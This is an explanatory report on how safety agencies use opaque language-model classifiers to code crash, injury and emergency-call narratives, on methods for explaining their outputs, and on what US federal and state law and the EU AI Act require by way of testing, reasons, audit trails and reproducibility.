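# Explaining the Decisions of Opaque Text Classifiers in Government Safety Data: Legal and Audit Requirements and What Current Methods Deliver

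## How safety agencies classify text, and why some classifiers are opaque

Police forces, labour agencies, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators keep large files of written accounts of accidents and near misses. Each account needs a category before anyone can count it, and software now assigns many of these categories. A program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories is called a classifier. The most accurate classifiers are language models. Engineers call them opaque, or black boxes, because nobody can tell why a model assigned a category by reading its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

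An opaque classifier is awkward for a public body, which may have to justify a decision to the person it concerns, reproduce a published figure years later, or satisfy an auditor. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining what such a classifier did. Discussions of these methods often confuse explaining a model, giving reasons for a decision, and showing that a system works. An agency can do any one of these and still fail at the other two.

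### What a safety record holds

A crash record has coded fields, such as "secondary crash: yes/no", and a narrative, the officer's free-text account of what happened. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, counted about five million usable narratives in the Texas crash database for 2017 to 2025, with a median length of 378 characters.

Coded fields cover only the details listed on the form. An officer may write that the driver had a seizure or that the car hydroplaned, but the Texas form has no field for hydroplaning. Where a field does exist, the studies of police data that Rafe and Das review show that it misses a real factor far more often than it records one that did not occur.

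The US Federal Highway Administration defines a secondary crash as one that results from an original crash, either at the scene or in the queue behind it. Kentucky's crash form has had a "Secondary Collision" field since 2007, but many officers took the phrase to mean a second impact within the same crash. They left many secondary crashes unmarked, and only 8–13% of the crashes they coded as secondary in 2015–2017 were actually secondary, according to *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2025).

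The example from here on is an invented narrative: "Unit 2 failed to slow for the queue from an earlier crash and struck Unit 1." "Unit" is police shorthand for a vehicle or other party. This is a secondary crash because the queue from an earlier crash led to the collision. The officer may still have left the secondary-crash box empty.

A person who reads the narrative will catch the omission, but reading is slow. In a Kentucky project that Zhang and Chen describe, seven students reviewed 8,000 crashes, spending about three minutes on each to check 20 coded fields against the narrative. The state has around 150,000 crashes a year, which would take 7,500 hours to review at that pace. A classifier can process all of them, flag records where field and narrative disagree, and fill in variables that the form never had.

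The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of work injuries and illnesses each year and assigns codes to each. For example, it codes a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor and fractured an arm as a janitor (37-2011) with a fracture (124) from a slipping fall (4312). Software assigned 26% of the occupation codes in 2014 and 90% in 2019, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The share fell to 65% in 2020. *A Scoping Literature Review of Natural Language Processing Application* (Ricketts, Barry and colleagues, 2023) found 61 papers on safety reports, half of them from aerospace and construction and another quarter from medicine and rail.

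However, a classifier can recover only what the officer wrote. When its output contradicts a coded field, either may be wrong, or the narrative may contain too little detail to tell. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) used Arkansas narratives averaging 35 words. They add that the same officer may have written both the narrative and the codes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

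### From keyword rules to language models

The oldest classifiers are lists of rules written by people. Zhang and Chen describe rules by Zheng and colleagues that identify secondary crashes by looking for a relationship word (ahead, another, earlier) and an event word (crash, accident). The example contains "earlier" and "crash", so a program that requires one of each returns yes. Anyone can see why it does, and can predict its mistakes. It would also return yes for "Unit 1 had dents from an earlier crash", and it would miss "Unit 2 failed to slow for traffic stopped behind a wreck". Injury data presents the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives this nurse's report as typical: "Patient slipped and employee tried to catch her". A rule keyed to "slipped" would record that the nurse fell.

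A classifier based on weighted word counts learns from data which words matter. The program counts each word in the narrative and multiplies the count by log(N/n), where N is the number of narratives in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. This scaling brings "the" close to zero and gives "queue" a much higher value. A statistical method called logistic regression then learns a weight for each word from narratives that people have already labelled. To classify a new narrative, the program multiplies each scaled count by the word's weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). In a made-up example, the constant is −2.0 and "earlier" contributes 1.5, "queue" 1.2, "crash" 0.2 and all the other words together 0.1. The total is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the narrative describes a secondary crash.

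A person with enough time can check that sum by hand, so the classifier is still readable. But it ignores word order. Swapping the vehicles, so that Unit 1 fails to slow and strikes Unit 2, moves the blame to the other driver and leaves the score unchanged.

Fine-tuned transformers use word order. A transformer is a type of neural network that splits the sentence into words and word fragments and represents each as a long list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard version of a model called RoBERTa. The lists pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this version. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from the other words to each word's list, in proportions that depend on the words themselves. By the last layer, the numbers for "crash" partly reflect "earlier" and "queue", so they differ from the numbers "crash" would have in another sentence. A small final layer turns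 the result into two scores, one for yes and one for no.

The model's developer first trains the network to fill in missing words in a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the parameters until the output matches the labels that human analysts gave. Zhang and Chen fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14,885 Kentucky narratives in 13 minutes. Nobody wrote a rule about queues, and there is no list of rules to consult.

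Prompted language models need no labelled examples. The agency supplies instructions and the narrative, and the model generates its answer piece by piece. Zhang and Chen's prompt cast the model as a senior traffic safety analyst and strictly defined a secondary crash. It ruled out closeness in time or place alone as evidence, and it covered difficult cases such as pileups in bad weather. The model had to return YES or NO, a probability, and an explanation of one or two sentences. For the example, the explanation might read, "Unit 2 struck Unit 1 in a queue caused by a previous crash." Both the explanation and the probability are generated text. Rafe and Das stress that a confidence figure written by a model does not measure how often the model is right.

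Rafe and Das tested a variant called Jev, from the company TypeSafe. It takes a narrative and a set of questions with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. Because it returns no text, there is no risk of a malformed answer, but it also gives no written explanation.

Comparisons of these systems often report precision, recall and F1, which can be illustrated with Zhang and Chen's trial of RoBERTa. Of 1,771 narratives from 2022, 437 described true secondary crashes. RoBERTa flagged 428, 390 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged records that are correct, here 390/428, or 0.91. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 390/437, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.90. Accuracy misleads when a category is uncommon, since a program that always returned "no" would be right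 on 75% of these narratives but find no secondary crashes. Precision can also determine how much people have to read. Tanguy and colleagues, whose aviation work Ricketts and colleagues review, proposed that reports classified with a precision of 95% or more could skip human review.

### Where the opacity comes from

Size alone is enough to make a classifier opaque. Meta publishes RoBERTa's 125 million parameters, and an agency that has fine-tuned its own copy can print out every one. The printout wouldn't explain a classification, because no single parameter stands for "queue" and the category depends on all of them together. The larger open models in the Kentucky trial have 70 billion parameters.

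A classifier can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A proprietary function may be simple. If a vendor sold a list of ten keywords as a service without revealing them, the agency using it could not say why the service had flagged the driver of Unit 2. TypeSafe had published no figures on whether Jev's probabilities matched real frequencies, so Rafe and Das had to check this themselves.

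The output of a prompted model is also unstable, because it depends on the wording of the prompt, the settings and the model version. Rafe and Das noticed that their question about aggression towards other road users was picking up police pursuits, so they added an exclusion to the wording and ran the same 2,000 narratives again. Among the 13 that mentioned a pursuit, the number of positives dropped from four to one, while results for the other yes/no questions hardly changed. The rewording worked as intended, but it also shows that a record's label can depend partly on a sentence an analyst added to the prompt. Zhang and Chen revised their prompt three times, and they list sensitivity to wording among the limitations of their study.

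Model versions are harder to identify. Bharati and colleagues ran six commercial models through ordinary paid web accounts, which displayed a public name such as "GPT-5.5 (High)" but no exact version. They did not record the settings, and they ran each year's narratives only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Rafe and Das guarded against unannounced model changes by logging the model identifier returned with every call. An agency can also run an open model on its own machines, as Zhang and Chen did because narratives contain names and licence numbers. This removes the secrecy and fixes the version, but the model's 70 billion parameters still make it opaque.

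### What counts as an explanation

An explanation can describe a whole model ("The classifier flags narratives that mention traffic backed up behind a previous crash") or a single decision ("It flagged this record because of the words 'queue from an earlier crash'"). With a weighted word count, anyone can read both directly from the weights, since the full list is the model and the sums for one narrative give the decision. With a transformer, someone has to estimate both using a separate method, which may be wrong.

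An explanation of a whole model and an explanation of one decision are poor substitutes for each other. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that an "explanation" commonly means a second, simpler model meant to copy most of what the black box does. The disputed record may be one where the simpler model doesn't match the black box. Conversely, knowing that "earlier" raised the score in one narrative is little help in predicting its effect in a phrase like "earlier that evening".

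An explanation of either sort can be convincing and false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Texas narratives are written in either mixed case or capitals, which roughly indicates which police agency wrote them. Suppose a classifier had learned this pattern and labeled the example "yes" mainly because it was in capitals, the style of an agency that works the congested interstates. An explanation that highlighted "queue from an earlier crash" would convince readers but hide the classifier's reliance on capitalization.

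Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from improvements in users' decisions. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights do not reflect how the model works. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from the other two qualities. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg would measure faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task.

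The explanations that language models write for their own answers call for particular care. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that these explanations tend towards plausibility, and suggests that training on human ratings may conflict with faithfulness. Researchers have mostly tested whether the explanations sound right, and have no agreed measure of whether the explanations are true to the model.

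### Who asks, and what hangs on the answer

The analyst reviewing a flagged record must decide whether to keep or remove the flag. Highlighting the phrase about the queue saves the analyst time. A reliable probability may save more, because the office can use it to choose which records to open. If eight in ten of the records scored at 0.8 turn out to be secondary crashes, the office can work out how many it must read to reach a given precision.

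An auditor usually arrives later and needs an audit trail to reconstruct what happened. The trail consists of the narrative as the model received it, the prompt, the model version and settings, the output, and what a human then did with it. If the version number is missing, highlighting phrases in the narrative doesn't replace it.

The driver of Unit 2, or the haulage company that employs the driver, wants to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are right, and how to contest them. Knowing how a transformer works internally would not help with these questions, but an official who read the narrative and gave reasons might be able to answer them all.

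People who use the statistics don't see individual records, so they need to know how often the classifier errs, in which direction, and whether that changes over time. In Texas, the share of crash records with an empty narrative fell from 8.24% in 2017 to zero in 2025, so a count drawn from narratives could rise over those years even if the crashes themselves did not change.

How much an explanation matters depends on what the agency does with the label. Suppose Kentucky only wants to correct its database. RoBERTa's 38 false flags and 47 misses partly cancel out, so its total of 428 secondary crashes is within about 2% of the true 437, although 85 individual records are wrong. A researcher could learn most of what matters from published error rates and a sample checked by hand. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) says an explanation may be unnecessary when no decision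 depends on the prediction. Statistics do inform decisions, though. When Rafe and Das added narrative variables to the Texas coded fields, the injury and fatal crashes attributed to nine factors rose by 10,747 a year, and the ranking of those factors changed.

If the same label triggers an investigation of the driver or an inspection of the company, it has the kind of consequence that tends to carry legal duties. The 47 misses then no longer offset the 38 false flags, because each false flag affects a particular driver or company. Whoever is flagged can fairly ask for reasons in their own case. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could do real damage, because it would persuade both them and the official to stop checking the label.

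Statutes, court rulings and audit standards determine what an agency owes each of these people. Evidence on whether explanation methods can provide it comes from mathematical proofs, controlled tests on models, experiments with human reviewers and trials on real safety records.

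## What United States law and policy require

No general federal statute requires a US agency to show how a classifier's parameters produced a category. Existing requirements concern how well the system works, what reasons officials give, and whether outsiders can reproduce a published figure. They come from a White House memorandum on AI, older laws on administrative decisions and government information, and the Constitution. State and local agencies, which create most crash records, are bound by the Constitution and their own states' laws.

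### The federal AI memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued the main rules on federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights, privacy, health, public safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to jobs, credit or government services. In several places it refers to "an individual or entity", so effects on a haulage company can count as well as effects on a driver.

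Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis", which OMB leaves undefined. Under a footnote in the OMB memorandum, AI may be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision, but human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the category. If an office opens investigations whenever a classifier flags a crash, the flag looks like a principal basis even though an official signs each letter. The agency has a good argument that the flag is not a principal basis if a clerk uses flags only to choose which narratives to read and decides each case from the narrative.

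Agencies have reasons to read the test narrowly. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Around the April 2026 compliance deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had identified no high-impact uses.

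OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include safety-critical functions of emergency services and traffic control systems, as well as law enforcement's use of AI to assess risks about individuals and identify suspects. A classifier that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first would fall under the presumption, but one that sorts last year's call transcripts for an annual report probably would not. An official can rebut the presumption by sending written documentation to the agency's chief AI officer.

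OMB's memorandum covers even the simplest learning systems, but it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. It therefore applies to the weighted word count and not to the keyword list for secondary crashes, although a person can check both by hand.

For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce its risks.
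2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor performance after deployment, with periodic human review, to catch harm and any change in the system, its data or the way people use it.
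4. Train operators to interpret the output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may adapt an appeals process it already has.
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and take the comments into account.

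An agency that cannot follow the required practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the practices where it can.

An agency could complete all seven without learning why its classifier flagged any particular record. OMB even provides for testing when the agency cannot see the code, model or data. Staff may query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. They could run Zhang and Chen's test on 1,771 Kentucky narratives this way on a closed commercial service, by submitting the narratives, comparing the answers with human labels and calculating precision and recall.

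OMB comes closest to asking for explainability when it says that agencies' internal policies should aim to promote the use of models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". RoBERTa needs far less computing power than the larger prompted models, but it is just as opaque. A readable classifier would fully meet the preference for explainability, but the wording lets an agency choose an opaque one if it performs better.

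### What the 2024 memorandum required

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which had separate categories for AI affecting safety and AI affecting rights. For AI affecting rights, agencies had to notify people when its use led to an adverse decision about them and tell them about any right to appeal. Agencies also had to let people opt out of some AI-enabled decisions.

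Even then, OMB told agencies to obey "any existing obligations to provide explanations" and created no new right to an explanation. In a footnote, it accepted that it might not be technically feasible to explain exactly how a machine-learning system reached its conclusion, and asked agencies to describe the data, the design and the context of the decision.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found more continuity than change between the two memoranda. The later one keeps the requirements for testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals, and the rule that an agency must comply or stop using the AI. It drops the duty to notify people and the opt-out, which Friedler and Selbst interpret as a shift from individual rights to risk management. Friedler had worked on the 2024 memorandum, but readers can confirm the deletions by comparing the two texts.

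The loss of notice weakens the remaining appeal, because a driver who receives a letter from an investigator may not know that software picked out the crash, and so may have no reason to ask for a review of the software's output.

M-25-21 was still in effect in late 2026. OMB's published list of memoranda included no replacement through June 24, 2026, and none had been reported by early December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added requirements for language models that agencies buy. The executive order behind it directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights (parameters).

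### Reasons for a decision

OMB memoranda are instructions within the executive branch, and members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce them. Courts do, however, apply the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when people challenge federal agencies.

Under section 555(e) of the act, an agency that denies a written request made in connection with a proceeding must promptly notify the person who made it and briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. Suppose the company that employs the driver of Unit 2 asks a federal regulator to withdraw a finding against it. "Our system classified this as a secondary crash" would be a poor statement of grounds for refusing, since it only repeats the result the company is disputing. A better statement would give the company a fact to contest, such as "The officer wrote that Unit 2 failed to slow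 for a queue from an earlier crash."

Courts can also set aside final agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal highway safety agency had not justified dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice. Its action is arbitrary if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

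Under this standard, courts look at the reasons the agency gave when it acted and do not accept reasons its lawyers devise later. This limits how much an explanation method can help an agency in court. An analyst could run one on an old classification and find that the word "queue" had raised the score, but that would not show that an official had considered the queue and found the driver responsible.

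In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) prompted ChatGPT to look for humanities grants with any connection to diversity programmes, and the government then ended more than 1,400 grants. Recipients argued before the Southern District of New York (2026) that mass termination "without individualized consideration" was arbitrary and capricious. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on grounds that did not require anyone to work out how ChatGPT had arrived at its labels. The terminations violated the First and Fifth Amendments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, and DOGE had no authority from Congress to decide which grants to end, according to LCW's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process*. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More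 Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes the judge as writing that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government licence for it.

### Figures that others can reproduce

Statistics that federal agencies publish are subject to information quality guidelines that OMB issued in 2002 under the Information Quality Act of 2000. The strictest requirements apply to "influential" information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. National crash or injury figures can meet this definition.

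For influential statistics, the agency must be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results. An independent analysis using the same data and methods should produce similar results, within an acceptable degree of imprecision. If privacy or trade secrets prevent the agency from releasing its data or methods, it must run especially rigorous checks on the results and document those checks. This exception matters for crash narratives because they contain personal details.

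Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, the information-quality rules still apply, where relevant, alongside the AI practices. For influential scientific information, a May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" also directs agencies to publish the models they used, with source code where applicable.

An opaque classifier can pass the reproducibility test. If an agency keeps the narratives and its own copy of RoBERTa, another analyst can run the model again and get the same 428 secondary crashes. Reproducing the figure does not make it correct, since the 428 would still include 38 false flags and omit 47 actual secondary crashes. If the agency instead uses a commercial chatbot and the provider replaces the model without notice, nobody can generate the figure again, even if the chatbot's labels were more accurate.

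A person affected by the information can ask the agency to correct it, and since 2019 OMB has told agencies to respond within 120 days. Courts offer little help if the agency refuses. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act does not give anyone a legal right to accurate information.

Reproduction also depends on what the agency keeps. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats outputs as likely federal records if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business, and it treats audit trails the same way if the agency captures them and uses them in its work. Records that an employee keeps purely for personal convenience do not count, as *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports. The guidance also says that some AI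 records may be "intermediary", which means an agency may destroy them once it has created the next record. An agency that treated a classifier's prompt and output as intermediary could fill in the coded field and then lawfully delete the material needed to reconstruct how that value was produced.

### The Houston teachers' case

The Constitution also requires government to use fair procedures, known as due process, when it takes away something a person has a legal right to keep, such as a licence or a tenured job. The most relevant ruling on secret calculations is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, which a federal court in Texas decided in 2017.

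The school district rated teachers with a statistical system, owned by the company SAS, that estimated how much a teacher had added to pupils' test results. The district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated its source code as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not replicate the scores from the information provided. The district also would not promptly fix a known error, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

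The judge found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The court did not order SAS to reveal its code. The judge reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it for such decisions and leave the trade secret intact. The teachers lost their separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, because governments may use imprecise methods under that constitutional test. The district later agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

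The ruling is persuasive authority from one trial court, and it came before any trial. Its facts also differ from those of a crash classifier in ways that help agencies. No document showed the true value of a teacher's contribution, so teachers could check a score only by checking the calculation. A crash label makes a claim about a narrative, so anyone with access to the narrative can check the label against it. Officials can also correct one label without changing the others.

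### Can an agency give reasons without opening the model?

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that the law does not bar government from using opaque machine learning responsibly. It distinguishes "fishbowl transparency" (public access to what government holds and does) from "reasoned transparency" (explanation of why government acted). Neither kind has ever required total disclosure. Agencies withhold trade secrets and some law enforcement information, and courts often defer to agencies on complex technical models.

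On this view, an agency gives adequate reasons by explaining what it designed the algorithm to do, how it built the algorithm, and how testing showed that it works. For a person facing an adverse decision, due process requires weighing the interests at stake, the risk of error and the burden of further safeguards. An accurate system lowers the risk of error. The agency can also show that the system worked as intended and let the person check the data about them. M-25-21 fits this argument closely, since it calls for a stated purpose, testing and a way to appeal.

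Evidence about a system is the same for everyone the system flags. If each of RoBERTa's 428 flags had pointed to a company, an agency could tell all 428 companies that its classifier has a precision of 0.91. That statement would be just as true for the 38 wrongly flagged companies, but it would not help them show that they were among the 38. An average over all flags provides neither the grounds of a particular denial, which Section 555(e) requires, nor a way to test an individual score, which the Houston teachers needed.

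Coglianese and Lehr have a good answer when an official checks the narrative and bases the decision on it. The classifier then only flags the record for review, and the officer's words supply the reason for the decision. Their answer does not apply if the agency acts on the label alone or the official merely confirms it. It is also weaker for categories that are matters of judgement. In Rafe and Das's trial, a sentence in the prompt determined whether a police pursuit counted as aggression towards other road users. An agency using that label against someone would need to disclose and defend its definition, which it can do without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

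### State and local agencies

M-25-21 and the federal Administrative Procedure Act apply only to federal agencies. A state highway department or city police force must still respect due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which is why the Houston teachers could bring their claim against a local school district. Most states also have their own administrative procedure and public records laws.

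Several states have added rules on government AI. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess an AI system's likely effects, especially unlawful discrimination, before deploying it. Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 of 2025 requires state agencies to disclose their use of generative or high-risk AI in decisions about individuals and businesses. A 2025 Montana law provides for human review of AI recommendations that affect a person's rights or duties.

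Texas Senate Bill 1964, passed in 2025, applies stricter standards to AI that is a controlling factor in decisions about a person's access to government services. Those standards may not cover a crash label that leads to an inspection of a haulage company, even though the label could matter more to the company than many decisions they do cover.

These laws rely on disclosure, assessment and human review, much as the federal memorandum does. None gives the driver of Unit 2 a right to an explanation of the classifier's internal reasoning.

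### One narrative, three uses

A classifier might label the narrative in which Unit 2 failed to slow for a queue from an earlier crash as a secondary crash, even though the officer left that box empty.

If the agency only corrects a statistic, nobody gains or loses anything because of this one record. A federal agency could reasonably conclude that the label is not high-impact, and publishing a count is often not a final action that a court will review. The information-quality rules apply once a federal agency publishes the figures. If the figures are influential, the agency needs to keep the narratives, the prompt and the model version, and to explain its method. These rules cover figures that a federal agency compiles from Kentucky's database and publishes, but not the database itself.

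The classifier has greater consequences when its counts help rank roads for funding. The new label might help move one stretch of interstate up the list for queue-warning signs while another drops off. If a federal agency awards the money and the counts largely determine the order, the use affects public safety and the seven practices should apply. If engineers weigh the counts among many other inputs, the agency can argue that they are not a principal basis. In either case, a final funding decision needs an explanation that meets the *State Farm* standard. That explanation would naturally address whether some police forces write fuller narratives than others, because the classifier would then find more secondary crashes on their roads. A county whose written application is denied can expect a brief statement of the grounds. State law governs a state's own ranking. Federal highway law also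 keeps data compiled to identify dangerous road sites out of evidence in damages suits, a protection the Supreme Court upheld in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003).

An enforcement referral triggers the most duties, but they apply late in the process. If a federal regulator sends an investigator to the company that owns Unit 2 because of the label, the regulator would have to apply OMB's general definition, since OMB's presumed list mentions risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement but not inspections of companies. If the label alone decides who gets a visit, it would seem to be the principal basis for the decision under that definition. However, courts rarely review a decision to investigate. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even issuing a formal complaint was not final agency action.

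The duty to give reasons applies if the regulator imposes a fine or suspends a licence. The regulator must then show what the driver did and let the company answer the evidence, and the narrative will be far more useful to both sides than any description of the model. The duty does not arise for a company that the investigator visits and clears. That company has borne the burden of a false flag and may not know that a classifier was involved, and since 2025 OMB has not required anyone to tell it.

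## What European, British and Canadian rules require

European Union (EU) law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that software makes or influences, which no general US statute does. The right appears in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Both laws set conditions on this right that exclude many of the classifiers safety agencies use.

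### Which classifiers count as high-risk

The AI Act's duties on records, transparency and oversight apply to high-risk AI systems. Text classifiers fall into this category mainly when their intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. A classifier's accuracy or opacity does not affect whether its use is listed. Neither the Act nor OMB's memorandum covers rules written entirely by people.

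Emergency calls are the clearest case. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch police, firefighters and ambulances or set their priority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that assigns a level of urgency to calls to 112, the European emergency number. Such a system is still high-risk when a person makes the decision, as when an AI assistant listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and a call-taker decides what to do. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, a set of examples on the Commission's help site, because it leaves the evaluation to the call-taker.

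It is less clear whether the high-risk list covers a classifier that codes last year's call transcripts for an annual report. Its task matches the wording "evaluate and classify emergency calls", but it cannot delay an ambulance. The Commission excludes a training simulator partly because it does not handle "incoming real-time calls", which suggests that coding old transcripts is outside the list too. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

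Point 6 covers five uses in law enforcement. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* examples include a system that analyses police reports and victims' statements to estimate someone's risk of domestic violence, and one that rates a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements. Both assess a particular person or piece of evidence. The Commission excludes software that compares crime reports to find offences by the same unknown person, predicts where road accidents will happen, checks whether drivers are speeding, or manages case files.

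Point 6 also leaves out administrative proceedings, so a labour inspectorate or aviation authority that reads incident reports will usually fall outside it. An employer's system could be high-risk under point 4(b), which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. A program that scored individual pilots from near-miss reports might be covered. The Commission would exclude a tool that points out possible mistakes only to the worker concerned.

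Annex III does not mention coding records for statistics. The nearest example on the AI Act Service Desk, software that finds migration trends in data that cannot identify anyone, is outside the list. Crash narratives do identify people, but a program that fills in the secondary-crash box or counts crashes on a stretch of road does not assess anyone for a listed purpose. Choosing which haulage companies to inspect is probably outside the list as well, because point 6 concerns individuals and criminal offences. The AI Act treats this use the same as correcting a statistic, although it could do far more harm to the company that owns Unit 2.

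A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The Commission's examples include software that sorts documents into categories before investigators check them for authenticity, provided the category does not affect that check. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

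### What the AI Act requires of a listed system

Suppose a passer-by calls 112 about the crash in the example and reports that the driver of Unit 1 is not responding. A classifier rates the call as non-urgent, a dispatcher accepts the rating, and the ambulance arrives late.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. An emergency service that buys the classifier is a deployer. If it fine-tunes RoBERTa itself and puts the result into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

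Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Article 12 does not expressly require a call classifier's log to contain the transcript, the prompt or the model version, so a service could keep a compliant log and still be unable to reconstruct the rating.

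The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. An inquest or lawsuit over the late ambulance could easily begin after that. If the service uses a commercial model, the vendor may hold the useful part of the log. A careful buyer would settle in the contract how long the logs are kept and who can access them.

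Article 13 requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and the input it needs. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical means the system has of providing information that helps to explain its output. The words "where applicable" leave room for a system that has no such means. Article 13 does not require the provider to give any information to the passer-by or the injured driver.

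Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The dispatcher should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly using any available interpretation tools, and override that output. The dispatcher must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the example, an investigator would want to know whether dispatchers ever rejected a "non-urgent" rating and whether they had time to.

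Before first using the system, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems. The minimum practices for US agencies include a similar assessment, but a reviewer inside the agency examines it.

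Article 26 requires deployers that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people to tell those people so, a duty that OMB dropped in 2025. For law enforcement, the narrower notice rules in the EU's police data directive apply instead.

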